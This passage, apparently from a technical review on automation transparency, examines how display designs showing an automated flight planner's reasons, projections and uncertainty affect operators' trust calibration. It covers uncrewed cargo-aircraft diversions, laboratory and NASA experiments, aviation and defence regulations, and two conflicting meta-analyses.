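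In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the evidence for the model and concluded that it would be premature to consider it either verified or validated. Verification would require designers to turn the levels into displays consistently, but the reviewers found inconsistencies even among researchers at the laboratory that developed the model. Validation would require the displays to affect performance as the model predicts, and they found mixed results. The inconsistent displays make these results harder to interpret, because a poor result may reflect one designer's version of Level 2 rather than a flaw in the model.

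The more serious problem for calibration is that a display can include all three levels of information and still not reveal an error. Suppose Norfield issued a new weather report at 13:50 because the wind had dropped, and the crosswind is now expected to be 12 knots, so the diversion is unnecessary. If the display left out the forecast's time of issue, every other line would look the same as for a sound plan. The 26 knots would still exceed the limit, the fuel figures would still add up, and the 70% would still be based on the old forecast.

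The levels also don't specify how to present a fact. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) distinguish descriptive explanations, which inform a person's decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person towards a particular choice. They tested both kinds at each of the three levels with 180 people. "Crosswind 26 knots, limit 20 knots" is descriptive, while "Norfield unsafe: divert to Easton" is prescriptive. Both could count as Level 2, but the second gives the operator nothing to check against another source.

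### A guide to information needs

Some of these objections are weaker if the model is a checklist rather than a scale. Chen and colleagues wrote that an operator may not need every level, so they were not committed to the view that more levels are always better. Designers using a checklist would also be expected to produce different displays for a supply robot and a cargo aircraft, because the operators make different decisions. The checklist would be useful for reminding designers to consider intentions, reasons and outcomes before leaving any of them out.

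This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the model's claims much weaker. An experiment that compares "Level 2" with "Level 3" would then test two particular displays, and readers could not apply its result to other displays with the same labels. A checklist also doesn't help designers choose between two facts at the same level.

A designer can fill that gap by starting from the kinds of errors the planner makes. For each kind, the designer asks which line on the display would differ from the same line in a sound plan, and what the operator could compare it with. If the planner sometimes uses an outdated forecast, the display should show when the forecast was issued, which the operator can compare with the latest airport report. If it sometimes overlooks a runway that points into the wind, the display should list the runways it considered, so that the operator can notice the missing one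 on a chart. If it sometimes uses the wrong crosswind limit, the display should show the limit. A line that would look the same whether or not the plan is sound, and that the operator cannot check, will not improve sensitivity, although it may make the operator more willing to accept plans.

This method only covers errors that somebody has anticipated. A more general list of inputs and constraints is still useful, because an operator may recognise a problem that the designer never thought of.

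### Automation that should stay in the background

A designer first has to decide which parts of the automation need explaining. Skraaning and colleagues develop the distinction between seeing into automation and seeing through it. In their comparison, a display that reveals the automation's workings is like a glass box, and automation with hidden workings is like a black box. They propose a translucent box between the two that gives the operator a limited but useful view. They found no established method for designing one.

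Hidden automation can be the right choice. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. The cargo aircraft will make similar small corrections in gusty air, and an operator who had to read a reason for each one would have no time to manage the diversion.

Their warning comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing presumed the system would work reliably in the background. Pilots' training for the new model did not cover it, nor did the flight manual mention it. In two crashes that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and the pilots fought a system they could not understand. A designer can leave automation hidden only if the operator will never have to intervene when it fails, and Boeing wrongly assumed this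 was true of MCAS.

Evidence from nuclear control rooms suggests that the benefit of transparency also depends on the kind of automation displayed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had dedicated displays, and the researchers did not find the same benefits.

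A planner that proposes a diversion is more like the procedure automation than like an interlock, so designers of uncrewed aircraft should not assume that the first two results apply to such a planner. However, the third experiment is weak evidence that transparency fails for such systems, because it changed both the display type and the automation type.

### Requirements from regulators and the US military

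Aviation authorities also have expectations about what an operator should be able to understand. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which offers guidance to companies seeking approval. It includes objectives for "operational explainability", which means giving users understandable information about how a system reached its results. Explanations should be clear and timely, and should let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI.

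The objective about judging a decision is close to calibrated trust. For the diversion, it would favour showing the forecast and the limit rather than just an instruction to divert. However, it does not set a hit rate or correct rejection rate that users must achieve with the explanation.

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flying uncrewed aircraft beyond the operator's line of sight, including for package deliveries. Under the proposal, a "flight coordinator" would oversee highly automated aircraft through a simple interface. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, so much of what the coordinator sees would depend on those standards. Simplicity can also conflict with transparency, since the simplest interface for the diversion would be a single button to approve it.

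The January 2023 edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomy in weapon systems, so it would not cover an unarmed cargo aircraft. Its interface clauses require that trained operators can readily understand the interface, get feedback from it on the system's status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Status feedback corresponds to part of Level 1. The three clauses do not mention the reasons for a proposed action or its predicted outcome.

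The EASA paper was guidance and the FAA text was a proposal at those dates, so a designer has to check what each authority has adopted since. None of the provisions described here calls for evidence of calibrated trust, such as separate acceptance rates for sound and wrong plans. A developer could address them all with a clear, well-explained display and still not know whether operators would notice that the forecast was three hours old.

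## Showing the reasons for a plan

An automated planner often scores several options on several factors, gives each factor a weight and proposes the option with the best total. A display of reasons shows parts of this calculation so the operator can check them against a map, a weather report or what they know about the mission.

### The parts of a reason

In the cargo example, suppose Weston's runway has reopened and the planner compares Easton and Weston as alternatives to Norfield. It scores each airport from 0 to 100 on three factors, multiplies each score by the factor's weight, and adds the results.

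| Factor | Weight | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind margin | 60% | 90 | 70 |
| Fuel left on landing | 30% | 60 | 70 |
| Cargo handling | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | 74 | 72 |

The planner recommends Easton, and each part of the table can reveal a different mistake. The operator can check the scores against known facts, and one who knows that Easton has just opened a freight terminal would doubt its score of 20 for cargo handling. The weights show how much each factor counts. If the aircraft is carrying blood for a hospital, 10% for cargo handling is probably too little. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, Weston would score 76 and Easton 60. The totals in the table are close, so an operator with a good reason to prefer Weston loses little by choosing it.

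The rows don't show factors that the planner left out. If a thunderstorm is moving towards Easton and the planner has no data on it, the table looks just as complete as before. To reveal the omission, the display has to show the factors the planner considered next to a separate record of the factors that exist. The vehicle selection task does this by repeating a storm's map symbol on the aid's graph if the aid took the storm into account. The map needs its own source of data, because if a storm is missing from both the map and the graph, the operator can't tell that the aid left it out.

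### Text, tables and graphics

Designers have presented reasons as sentences, tables, and graphics such as bars and symbols. A sentence works well for a single cause, such as a closed runway, but less well for comparing three airports on five factors, because the operator would have to remember fifteen values while reading. Bars make that comparison quick, but a bar alone doesn't show what determined its length.

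*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a hydraulic component needed replacing immediately, soon or not at all, with help from a machine-learning model. They saw a graph of how much weight each measurement carried, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved the students' reliance decisions, trust, performance or workload, though an experiment with 24 people could easily have missed a modest benefit. She also limited the number and depth of the model's decision trees to make the model easier to understand, so showing reasons can constrain the design of the software as well as the display.

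In a larger experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) gave 142 students the vehicle selection task with one of three displays. The first group saw only the map and the weights. The second also saw rows whose height showed each capability's weight, and bars showing each vehicle's final score. The third saw all of this plus how each score was calculated, including symbols for the factors the aid had counted.

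If the aid missed a storm, students in the second group would see only a bar of the wrong length, and to catch the error they had to work out the right score from the map. Students in the third group could look for the missing symbol.

The third group took 15.7 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for the second, and rated their workload at 53 out of 100, compared with 59. However, they were no better at choosing the right vehicle or judging whether the aid's information was accurate. Showing the working therefore seems to have made checking faster and easier, but no more successful. It also raised trust from 2.14 to 2.57 on a five-point scale, although the aid was equally reliable for both groups and they were about equally good at spotting its errors.

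Gegoff and colleagues attribute the time saved to their simple symbols. They contrast these with the complex visualisations and text explanations in some earlier experiments on uncrewed vehicles, which may have burdened operators more. But both of their displays were graphical, so the result can't show that graphics work better than text. The students may have been faster simply because they no longer had to redo the aid's arithmetic, and a well-arranged table of numbers might have saved them as much time.

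### When the operator knows something the agent doesn't

Mercado led the experiment most often cited in favour of showing reasons, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played the operator of a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a top plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. The first display showed the plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its uncertainty.

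The agent's top recommendation was wrong on three of the eight missions with each display, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An operator who always took the top plan would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

Performance, trust and perceived usability all improved as transparency increased. Response time did not increase, and neither did workload, which the researchers assessed with both ratings and objective measures. This was encouraging because earlier experiments had found that transparency improved performance and the calibration of trust but also slowed responses and increased workload.

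The kind of error probably helped, because participants knew a fact the agent had not used and only needed to notice that it was missing from the reasons. An error would be much harder to spot if the agent had the intelligence report but miscalculated a travel time. The errors were also frequent enough to give participants good reason to keep reading the display, which highly reliable autonomy would not do.

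Reasons may not account for the whole improvement, because the third display also showed uncertainty. The experiment also measures each participant's misuse only coarsely. Each display had three wrong plans, so one more correct rejection raises a participant's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points, and only the group averages mean much.

### The RoboLeader convoys

Showing operators more of an agent's reasoning does not always lead to better decisions. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps an operator reroute a convoy. Participants supervised three vehicles moving through a simulated landscape while looking for targets on camera feeds. Icons on a map marked possible events along the route, and a commander sent messages about whether there was activity in the area. When RoboLeader recommended leaving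 the planned route, participants had to accept or reject the change.

Each participant saw one of three displays, assigned at random. The first showed only a notice of the recommended change, the second added the reason for it, and the third also added the age of the report behind that reason. The researchers measured complacency by counting the wrong recommendations that participants accepted. They separately counted the sound recommendations that participants rejected.

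In the first experiment, participants saw events on their current route but knew nothing about the alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. Wright first reported the experiments in her dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), where she also found that this access did not slow participants' responses or increase their workload, and that it appeared to improve their performance on the secondary task. But information that created ambiguity encouraged complacency again, and participants then performed worse and calibrated their trust less well.

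In the second experiment, participants could see events on both routes. The agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency and did not improve trust or situation awareness, although participants were more satisfied with their own performance and found the task less mentally demanding. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. Ambiguous information again appeared to encourage complacency. Performance was poorer and, this time, decision times were also shorter, which suggests that participants were scrutinising the recommendations less.

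Showing the age of the report seems to have made people more willing to accept a wrong plan, which is a problem for the advice to show when a forecast was issued. This may be because an age is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. An operator who reads "Forecast issued at 11:00" has a reason to doubt the diversion but may not know whether three hours matters, and may leave the decision to the software if they can't settle the doubt. If the display showed "Forecast issued at 11:00. Newer report available: 13:50", the operator would know what to do next. But the lack of a comparison can't be the full explanation, because the problem persisted in the second experiment, where participants had more to compare.

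Wright also compared the two experiments. Participants who could see events on both routes rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whichever display they had, and reported trusting the agent less. The extra rejections are an improvement only if the rejected plans were wrong. Differences between the two experiments' participants may also account for part of the effect.

Still, it raises the question of whether a display should explain the agent's reasoning or give operators a better view of the task itself. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) compared these approaches. People who saw task context agreed with the final recommendations about as often as people who saw explanations, but they tended to over-rely on the system less and were better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong. The two approaches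 increased mental demand equally.

For the diversion, the display could provide context by showing the latest weather at all three airports, regardless of which reports the planner used. An operator who sees a 12-knot crosswind in Norfield's 13:50 report can then recognise that the 26-knot figure in the planner's explanation is out of date.

### Separating the information from the recommendation

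If the operator's own view of the task matters so much, a designer might keep the extra information and remove the recommendation. Some researchers expect this to reduce overtrust, because the operator has to work out an answer instead of accepting one. Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea in their 2025 experiment. Each student completed 60 missions in which the aid recommended a vehicle and 60 in which it did not, with the same level of extra information in both.

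The aid recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions. It made errors that did not affect its recommendation about as often as it recommended the wrong vehicle. After choosing a vehicle, students with extra information also had three seconds to say whether that information was accurate.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% |
| Time for a correct choice | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
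| Accuracy of information judged correctly | 94% | 93% |

Recommendations made students' choices faster and more accurate. With recommendations, the students were also right more often than the aid alone, so they must have rejected a good share of its wrong advice. They were worse at recognising inaccurate information when they had a recommendation, which fits the theory that people scrutinise information less when they are given an answer. This difference was statistically significant, but at about one percentage point, or less than one mission in a block of 60, it is too small to matter much by itself.

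The experiment may understate the problem because, on every mission, students were asked whether the information was accurate and then told whether they had judged it correctly. Operators in service seldom get such prompts or feedback, and without them might check the information less, especially when a recommendation is waiting for approval.

When students received a recommendation, those who also had extra information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. When there was no recommendation, the extra information made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that it would help more when students had to decide for themselves.

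This pattern rests on one comparison being statistically significant and the other not, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. The direct test, an interaction between information and recommendation, was not significant (p = .28). It is safer to conclude that the experiment doesn't support removing recommendations than that information is useless without them.

It does fit the group's earlier results in another way. When students had a recommendation, extra information raised their sensitivity and made them more inclined to agree with the aid.

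### A diversion planner for ground operators

The laboratory tasks above are simple, and students performed many of them. NASA has studied a task much closer to the cargo example, with professional pilots and dispatchers. Its Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. NASA developed it for a concept in which airliners would fly with smaller crews and an operator on the ground would help manage diversions. Dao et al. (2015) ran an exploratory evaluation of a recommender of this kind at a simulated ground station.

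The planner considers runways within 200 nautical miles. It estimates the risk of each from factors including distance, weather along the way, runway length and surface, crosswind, terrain, and the number of people living under the approach path. An operator would otherwise have to gather this information from separate sources.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find landing places for six aircraft under time pressure, which makes 432 diversions in all. The pilots used three displays:

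- The baseline display showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
- The value display added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%.
- The logic display added sentences explaining the estimate, with the relevant factors for the route, approach and landing.

With all three displays, pilots could check the planner's reasoning by opening the information it had used. The displays differed in how much of that reasoning they presented. The best available option had at least an 80% chance of a landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the rest. After a failed attempt, the aircraft had to fly around and try again.

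Trust rose with transparency and was highest with the logic display. The pilots also checked the recommendations less. They looked at the recommended airport's approach chart or its recorded weather broadcast for 62–65% of diversions with the baseline display, compared with 28–44% with the other two displays.

This drop seems to be due to the percentage alone and not the explanatory sentences, because pilots checked about equally often with the value and logic displays. The percentage also affected how often pilots looked at airports other than the recommended one. When an aircraft had a good option, they did this about 74% of the time with the baseline display and 37–38% with the value and logic displays. When an aircraft had only poor options, they did it about three-quarters of the time with every display.

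So pilots seem to have believed the planner's estimate of a 55% chance of landing, but not that this was the best chance available. Sadler and colleagues call for more research on why. Designers could test showing the next-best airports and their percentages beside the recommendation. An operator who sees 55% for the first choice and 48% and 41% for the next two has less need to search for a better option.

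The paper's abstract also lists greater agreement with the planner as an effect of transparency, but the display made no statistically significant difference to how often pilots accepted the planner's recommendation. Pilots accepted it for 73–95% of diversions across all conditions. They accepted it significantly less often when the risk was high.

A larger problem for calibration is that the planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation. The experiment included no deliberately wrong plans, so it has no correct rejection rate and can't show whether the drop in checking was sensible. A display that halves the rate of checking gives pilots more time for the next aircraft when the planner's advice is sound. But if the planner is using a three-hour-old forecast, a pilot who skips the weather broadcast can miss the planner's error because they don't learn that the wind has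 dropped.

The interviews afterwards suggest that the logic display did not explain the planner very well. One pilot proposed changing how the planner made decisions, but the method he or she described was effectively the one it already used. Many pilots also complained about having to open so many menus, and wanted current weather on the screen at all times and the approach chart shown with each recommendation. Those changes would make the recommendations easier to check, which may reduce overtrust more than adding another sentence of explanation.

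### Letting the operator change the weights

A later version of the ground station, described by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, replaced some of this with a table comparing the airports on every factor. The table used units operators already knew, so distance appeared in nautical miles instead of as a score. The weights appeared above the table and depended on the kind of emergency. For a sick passenger, the planner gave more weight to arrival time and to the distance from the airport to a hospital. In one example, it recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who thought an early landing mattered more could change the weights and run the planner again.

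Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without the new features, in two 50-minute sessions. They followed up to 30 aircraft at once and made about six diversions per session. All six preferred the new version. Their average confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions was also higher with it, at 7.8 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.3 without the new features. One participant said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

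The other comparisons between sessions mostly showed no significant difference, though with six people only a very large effect would show up reliably. Participants were neutral about relying on the planner "without hesitation" in both versions, and one remarked that it still "needs some TLC to be trusted". The new version also changed several things at once, adding an electronic checklist as well as the table and the weights. Both versions kept the earlier window with its written reasons. The result is good evidence that professionals like to see and adjust the weights, but it doesn't show that they chose better airports, and operators can also become more confident in bad choices.

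Adjustable weights also change what counts as a correct rejection, because an operator can move the weights until a favourite airport ranks first and then be recorded as accepting the planner's recommendation. A log of the original weights and each change would let an evaluator tell this from real agreement.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Showing the reasons for a plan helped Mercado's participants, had mixed effects on the RoboLeader operators, and led NASA's pilots to check less, without a clear effect on their choices. Two reviews from 2023 pooled experiments statistically to estimate the general effect of transparency, but reached different conclusions.

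Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency improves accuracy. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. Both reviews cover many kinds of displays, not just those that show reasons.

The two reviews differ first in which experiments they included. According to Rajabiyazdi, the other review drew on 81 studies and did not specify its basis for comparing them. She required randomised controlled trials in which people faced uncertainty and had something to lose. She also sorted experiments by how much the display had changed. Her main analysis covered only those that added a single type of information to an otherwise identical display. Ten of the 46 eligible experiments went into that analysis.

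Her rule makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves few experiments, so the average is imprecise. Suppose, for illustration, that transparency has an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, on a scale where 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If ten studies estimate this effect with a combined standard error of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.89. Because the interval includes zero, the reviewer can't conclude that transparency helps. With 81 similar studies, the standard error would fall to about 0.09 and the interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.57, a clear benefit. The two reviews could therefore reach different conclusions even if the underlying effect were the same.

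The reviews may also have pooled different effects. A display that adds several types of information at once may help more than one that adds a single type, and Rajabiyazdi's main analysis left out displays that add several. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) also found trends suggesting that transparency helps most when automation is less reliable. If so, a review with more experiments on unreliable aids would tend to find a larger benefit.

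Unpublished results are another concern. If researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which transparency worked, any average of published experiments will be too high, however many there are. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the individual studies when she presented her results. Some papers also reported their data too incompletely for her to include.

In the abstract of a talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction, she noted that different ways of implementing transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar settings. She allows for this in her analysis by assuming that the true effect varies between experiments and asking what range of effects to expect in a new system. If the true effects had an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, transparency would improve performance in most systems but worsen it in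 about one in six. A designer who knew the average exactly would still have to test a new display to find out whether it helped.

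## Showing projected actions and their uncertainty

A projection describes what will happen if the operator accepts a plan, whereas the reasons for the plan describe how the autonomy arrived at it. An operator can often judge the projected outcome without understanding the planner. For example, if a hospital in Norfield needs the blood on board by 16:00, a plan that delivers it at 17:00 is wrong regardless of the weights the planner used.

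### Forms of projection

For the cargo aircraft's diversion, a display could project the flight in five ways.

| Form | On the display | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended route | A line on the map from the aircraft to Easton | A route through closed airspace |
| Next actions on a timeline | Turn at 14:01, descend at 14:30, land at 14:40 | Two aircraft that need the operator at the same moment |
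| Branch | If Easton closes: land at Weston | A backup that will not work, since Weston's runway is closed |
| Fuel and arrival | Easton at 14:40, with 55 minutes of fuel left | A wrong assumption about speed or fuel consumption |
| Last moment to intervene | Latest turn for Easton with full reserve: 14:26 | A plan that the autonomy presents as more urgent than it is |

The route is the quickest to check because the operator only has to compare a line with a map. But the line doesn't show when the aircraft will reach each point. A route through clear air looks safe even if a storm will have moved onto it by the time the aircraft arrives, so the operator also needs arrival times along the line or a forecast for those times.

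Showing the plan's conditional branches prepares operators for actions that would otherwise surprise them. The Watchkeeper pilot at Aberporth cut the engine after the software had aborted the landing and the aircraft had begun to climb. If the screen had shown a line such as "If the aircraft does not register ground contact, it will go around" during the approach, the climb might have looked less like a fault.

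Operators can also test a fuel prediction during the flight. The aircraft had fuel for 95 minutes at 14:00, so at 14:20 it should have enough for 75. If the gauge shows 70, the aircraft is burning fuel a quarter faster than planned, perhaps because of ice, and it will reach Easton with about 45 minutes of fuel instead of 55.

The operator can divert the aircraft to Easton until 14:26. It has fuel for 95 minutes and must keep 30 in reserve, so it can fly for another 65. If it continues towards Norfield for 26 minutes, until 14:26, it will be about 39 minutes from Easton, which uses up the 65 minutes (assuming straight flight at constant speed). The operator can therefore spend up to 26 minutes looking for a newer weather report before deciding, but an aircraft that turns at 14:26 lands at 15:05 with only its reserve fuel left.

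The planner calculates all these projections from the same data as the plan, so a projection exposes an error only when the predicted result conflicts with something the operator knows or can look up.

### A robot that travels with infantry

Some of the evidence on projection comes from experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule in Selkowitz's studies. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had three groups of 15 students watch the robot move along a set path. The first group saw only red, yellow or green icons for the current status of the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map that explained changes in status, such as rough terrain or radio jamming. The third group saw all of this, plus icons for the robot's predicted status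 at the end of the route and fainter colours for zones where the robot's assessment was uncertain.

The students answered 11 questions about trust before and after watching the robot, for a maximum score of 77.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, reasons, projection and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Only the group with reasons but no projection gained trust, and the difference in change between groups was just statistically significant (p = .045). The two groups with fuller displays finished at almost the same level, and the projection group gained nothing mainly because it started higher, before the robot had moved. The result therefore does not show that projection cancelled the benefit of reasons. Corrected comparisons between individual groups were not significant. On a second questionnaire, the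 same group was again the only one to gain trust, but the difference in change between groups was far from significant (p = .68). Boyce and colleagues recommend treating the experiment as a pilot.

Situation awareness did not clearly differ either. On the four questions comparable across all three groups, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall test found a difference, but follow-up tests did not show which groups differed. The two groups with fuller displays also scored about the same on questions about hazards. However, the eight questions tested projection poorly. Students were asked, for example, which resources were currently green, how many hazard zones were visible and what the robot had last driven through. At most one question, about which resource should concern the robot least, was about the future.

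Perhaps for that reason, the students seem to have ignored the predictions. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students in the projection group named the current status icons and none named the predicted ones. Boyce and colleagues suggest making predictions look less like current status. The students may also have had no use for predictions, because they watched the robot but didn't decide where it went.

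A later experiment was a better test of projection. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 people monitor the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays, and the researchers varied the order. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the first display showed the robot's state, surroundings and goal, along with the strongest influence on its reasoning. The second added the robot's main motive, such as saving time. The third added predictions, including the robot's resource use and arrival time. The fourth marked uncertain information with a halo around the icon.

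Adding predictions to the reasons on the display helped people answer questions about the robot's future state, as expected, since the display now contained much of the answer. It also improved their understanding of why the robot acted as it did. Seeing that a short route will drain the battery may explain a detour better than a symbol that stands for "resources". Trust was also higher with predictions. Marking uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Workload was the same with all four displays.

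These participants only monitored the robot, so the results do not show whether they would have accepted a sound plan or rejected a wrong one.

### The IMPACT experiment

Stowers, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, had people defend a base with a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles and judge plans from a software agent that managed the team and advised them. The researchers compared three displays, each with more information than the last. The fullest included the uncertainties in the agent's plans.

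Participants performed better with the fuller displays, and their trust was better calibrated. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues consider this delay minor, which it would be for an operator with 26 minutes to decide on a diversion, but not for one whose aircraft is about to hit the sea.

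It is less clear whether the improvement came from showing projections or the agent's reasoning, because descriptions of the second display differ. In Bhaskara's comparison, which draws on a 2016 report, the display added predicted outcomes. In the 2020 paper's abstract, it added the agent's reasoning to a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes.

In both descriptions, uncertainty came last. Bhaskara reports that participants rated the display as less usable once it included uncertainty. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that trust rose as displays became more transparent but stopped rising when they added uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, trust rose only with the display that included uncertainty.

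Trust that stops rising is not necessarily a bad result if it fell for the plans that depended on doubtful information and held for the others. An average over all plans can't show whether this happened.

### Isolating the effect of projection

Most experimenters add projection to displays that already show goals and reasons, so their results apply only to people who have also seen the reasons. An operator who has read that a detour avoids a headwind can already guess that it will save fuel, so a fuel prediction may appear to add little, even if it would have helped a great deal without the reasons. Boyce and colleagues also added projection and uncertainty in one step, which makes it impossible to separate their effects.

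A cleaner experiment would compare four displays: the proposed plan alone, with reasons, with projection, and with both. The researchers could then estimate the effect of projection with and without reasons. They would also need two kinds of wrong plan. Some should have sensible reasons but a bad outcome, such as a safe route that delivers the blood after the hospital's deadline. Others should show an acceptable outcome on the screen but have a flaw in the reasons, such as an outdated forecast. Using only the first kind would make projection look better than it is, and using only the second would make it look useless.

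### A timeline that made operators worse

Predictions can also draw attention away from the present. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people with flying, military or drone experience supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The operators had to arm and fire at each target within a set time window. They could ask for a later window if they expected an aircraft to be late or too much work at once. The chance of a request succeeding fell from almost certain 15 minutes ahead to zero at the deadline.

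Each operator had one of four schedule displays:

- a table of target windows and arrival times
- a colour-coded timeline of each aircraft's next 15 minutes
- the same timeline with predictions of when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and advice on which target to delay
- the same timeline without those predictions, with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it

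With seven unexpected events in a half-hour session, operators performed about equally well on all four displays. With 13 events, those who had the workload predictions performed worst and asked for the most delays, an average of 27.

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, put much of the blame on how the display presented its predictions. The display highlighted busy periods and muted the rest of the timeline, so operators paid less attention to aircraft that were running late. This was the wrong priority, because a late aircraft was sure to miss its target, while a busy period only might cause a miss. Operators kept requesting delays to clear the highlighted periods, which added to their work, and as they got busier they relied even more on whatever stood out. The display also didn't show how a delay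 would affect the rest of the schedule, although fixing one conflict could create another.

The predictions for the next five minutes were likely to be right, and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less so, but they looked the same on the screen. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators allowed for the difference when they had time, but treated all the predictions as equally likely when they were overloaded. This is a form of overtrust, since operators neglected a current problem to deal with a future one that might never happen.

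Only three operators used each display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The third display also combined predictions with highlighting and advice, any of which could have caused the harm. The plain timeline projected the next 15 minutes too, with no apparent harm. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about making doubtful predictions conspicuous, but not a reason to remove timelines.

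### Showing the consequences of a change

The researchers then redesigned the display, as described in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010). They replaced the highlighting with a dashed outline, and the advice with a small diagram for each aircraft, called StarVis. In each diagram, triangles grow out of a grey rectangle, with late arrivals on one side and conflicts on the other. A taller triangle means more targets are affected. If the operator ticks a target, yellow triangles show the new problems that delaying it could cause.

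One version of StarVis showed these consequences only for the aircraft assigned to that target. The other showed them for all four aircraft, which should be more useful because a conflict involves more than one aircraft. Fifteen people used one of these versions or the plain timeline.

Operators who used the single-aircraft version performed better than those with the plain timeline (p = .009) and those with the four-aircraft version (p = .004), and their situation awareness held up when the number of unexpected events rose. The four-aircraft version was no better than the plain timeline. To understand one delay, its users had to read up to four diagrams and work out what had changed. Cummings and colleagues report that these users ticked and unticked the same target about 18 times on average, compared with 9 for users of the single-aircraft version.

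Designers can cut projections down too far. *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings, 2007) compared StarVis with a simpler bar chart that left out conflicts and showed only late arrivals, the more serious problem. StarVis produced better performance. The single-aircraft version may also suit this task especially well because the four aircraft worked independently. If two aircraft had to land on the same runway, a display that showed a delay's effect on only one of them could hide the most important consequence. Cummings and Brzezinski leave open how such displays would work with aircraft that cooperate.

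### Uncertainty about the environment

Fading the later predictions on the timeline, or otherwise marking them as less certain, might have kept operators from acting on them. The evidence that operators benefit from seeing uncertainty is mixed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The halos on the squad robot's display made no measurable difference.

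One reason for the disagreement is that "uncertainty" covers different things. It can mean uncertainty about the environment, such as how strong the wind will be or whether there is a jammer behind the hill. It can also mean the autonomy's confidence that its recommended plan is the right one. The 70% on the diversion display is the first kind, because it is the chance of too much crosswind at Norfield, not the chance that Easton is the best choice. Even a 30% chance of too much wind could justify diverting, because an aircraft that tried Norfield and failed would reach Easton with less than its required reserve.

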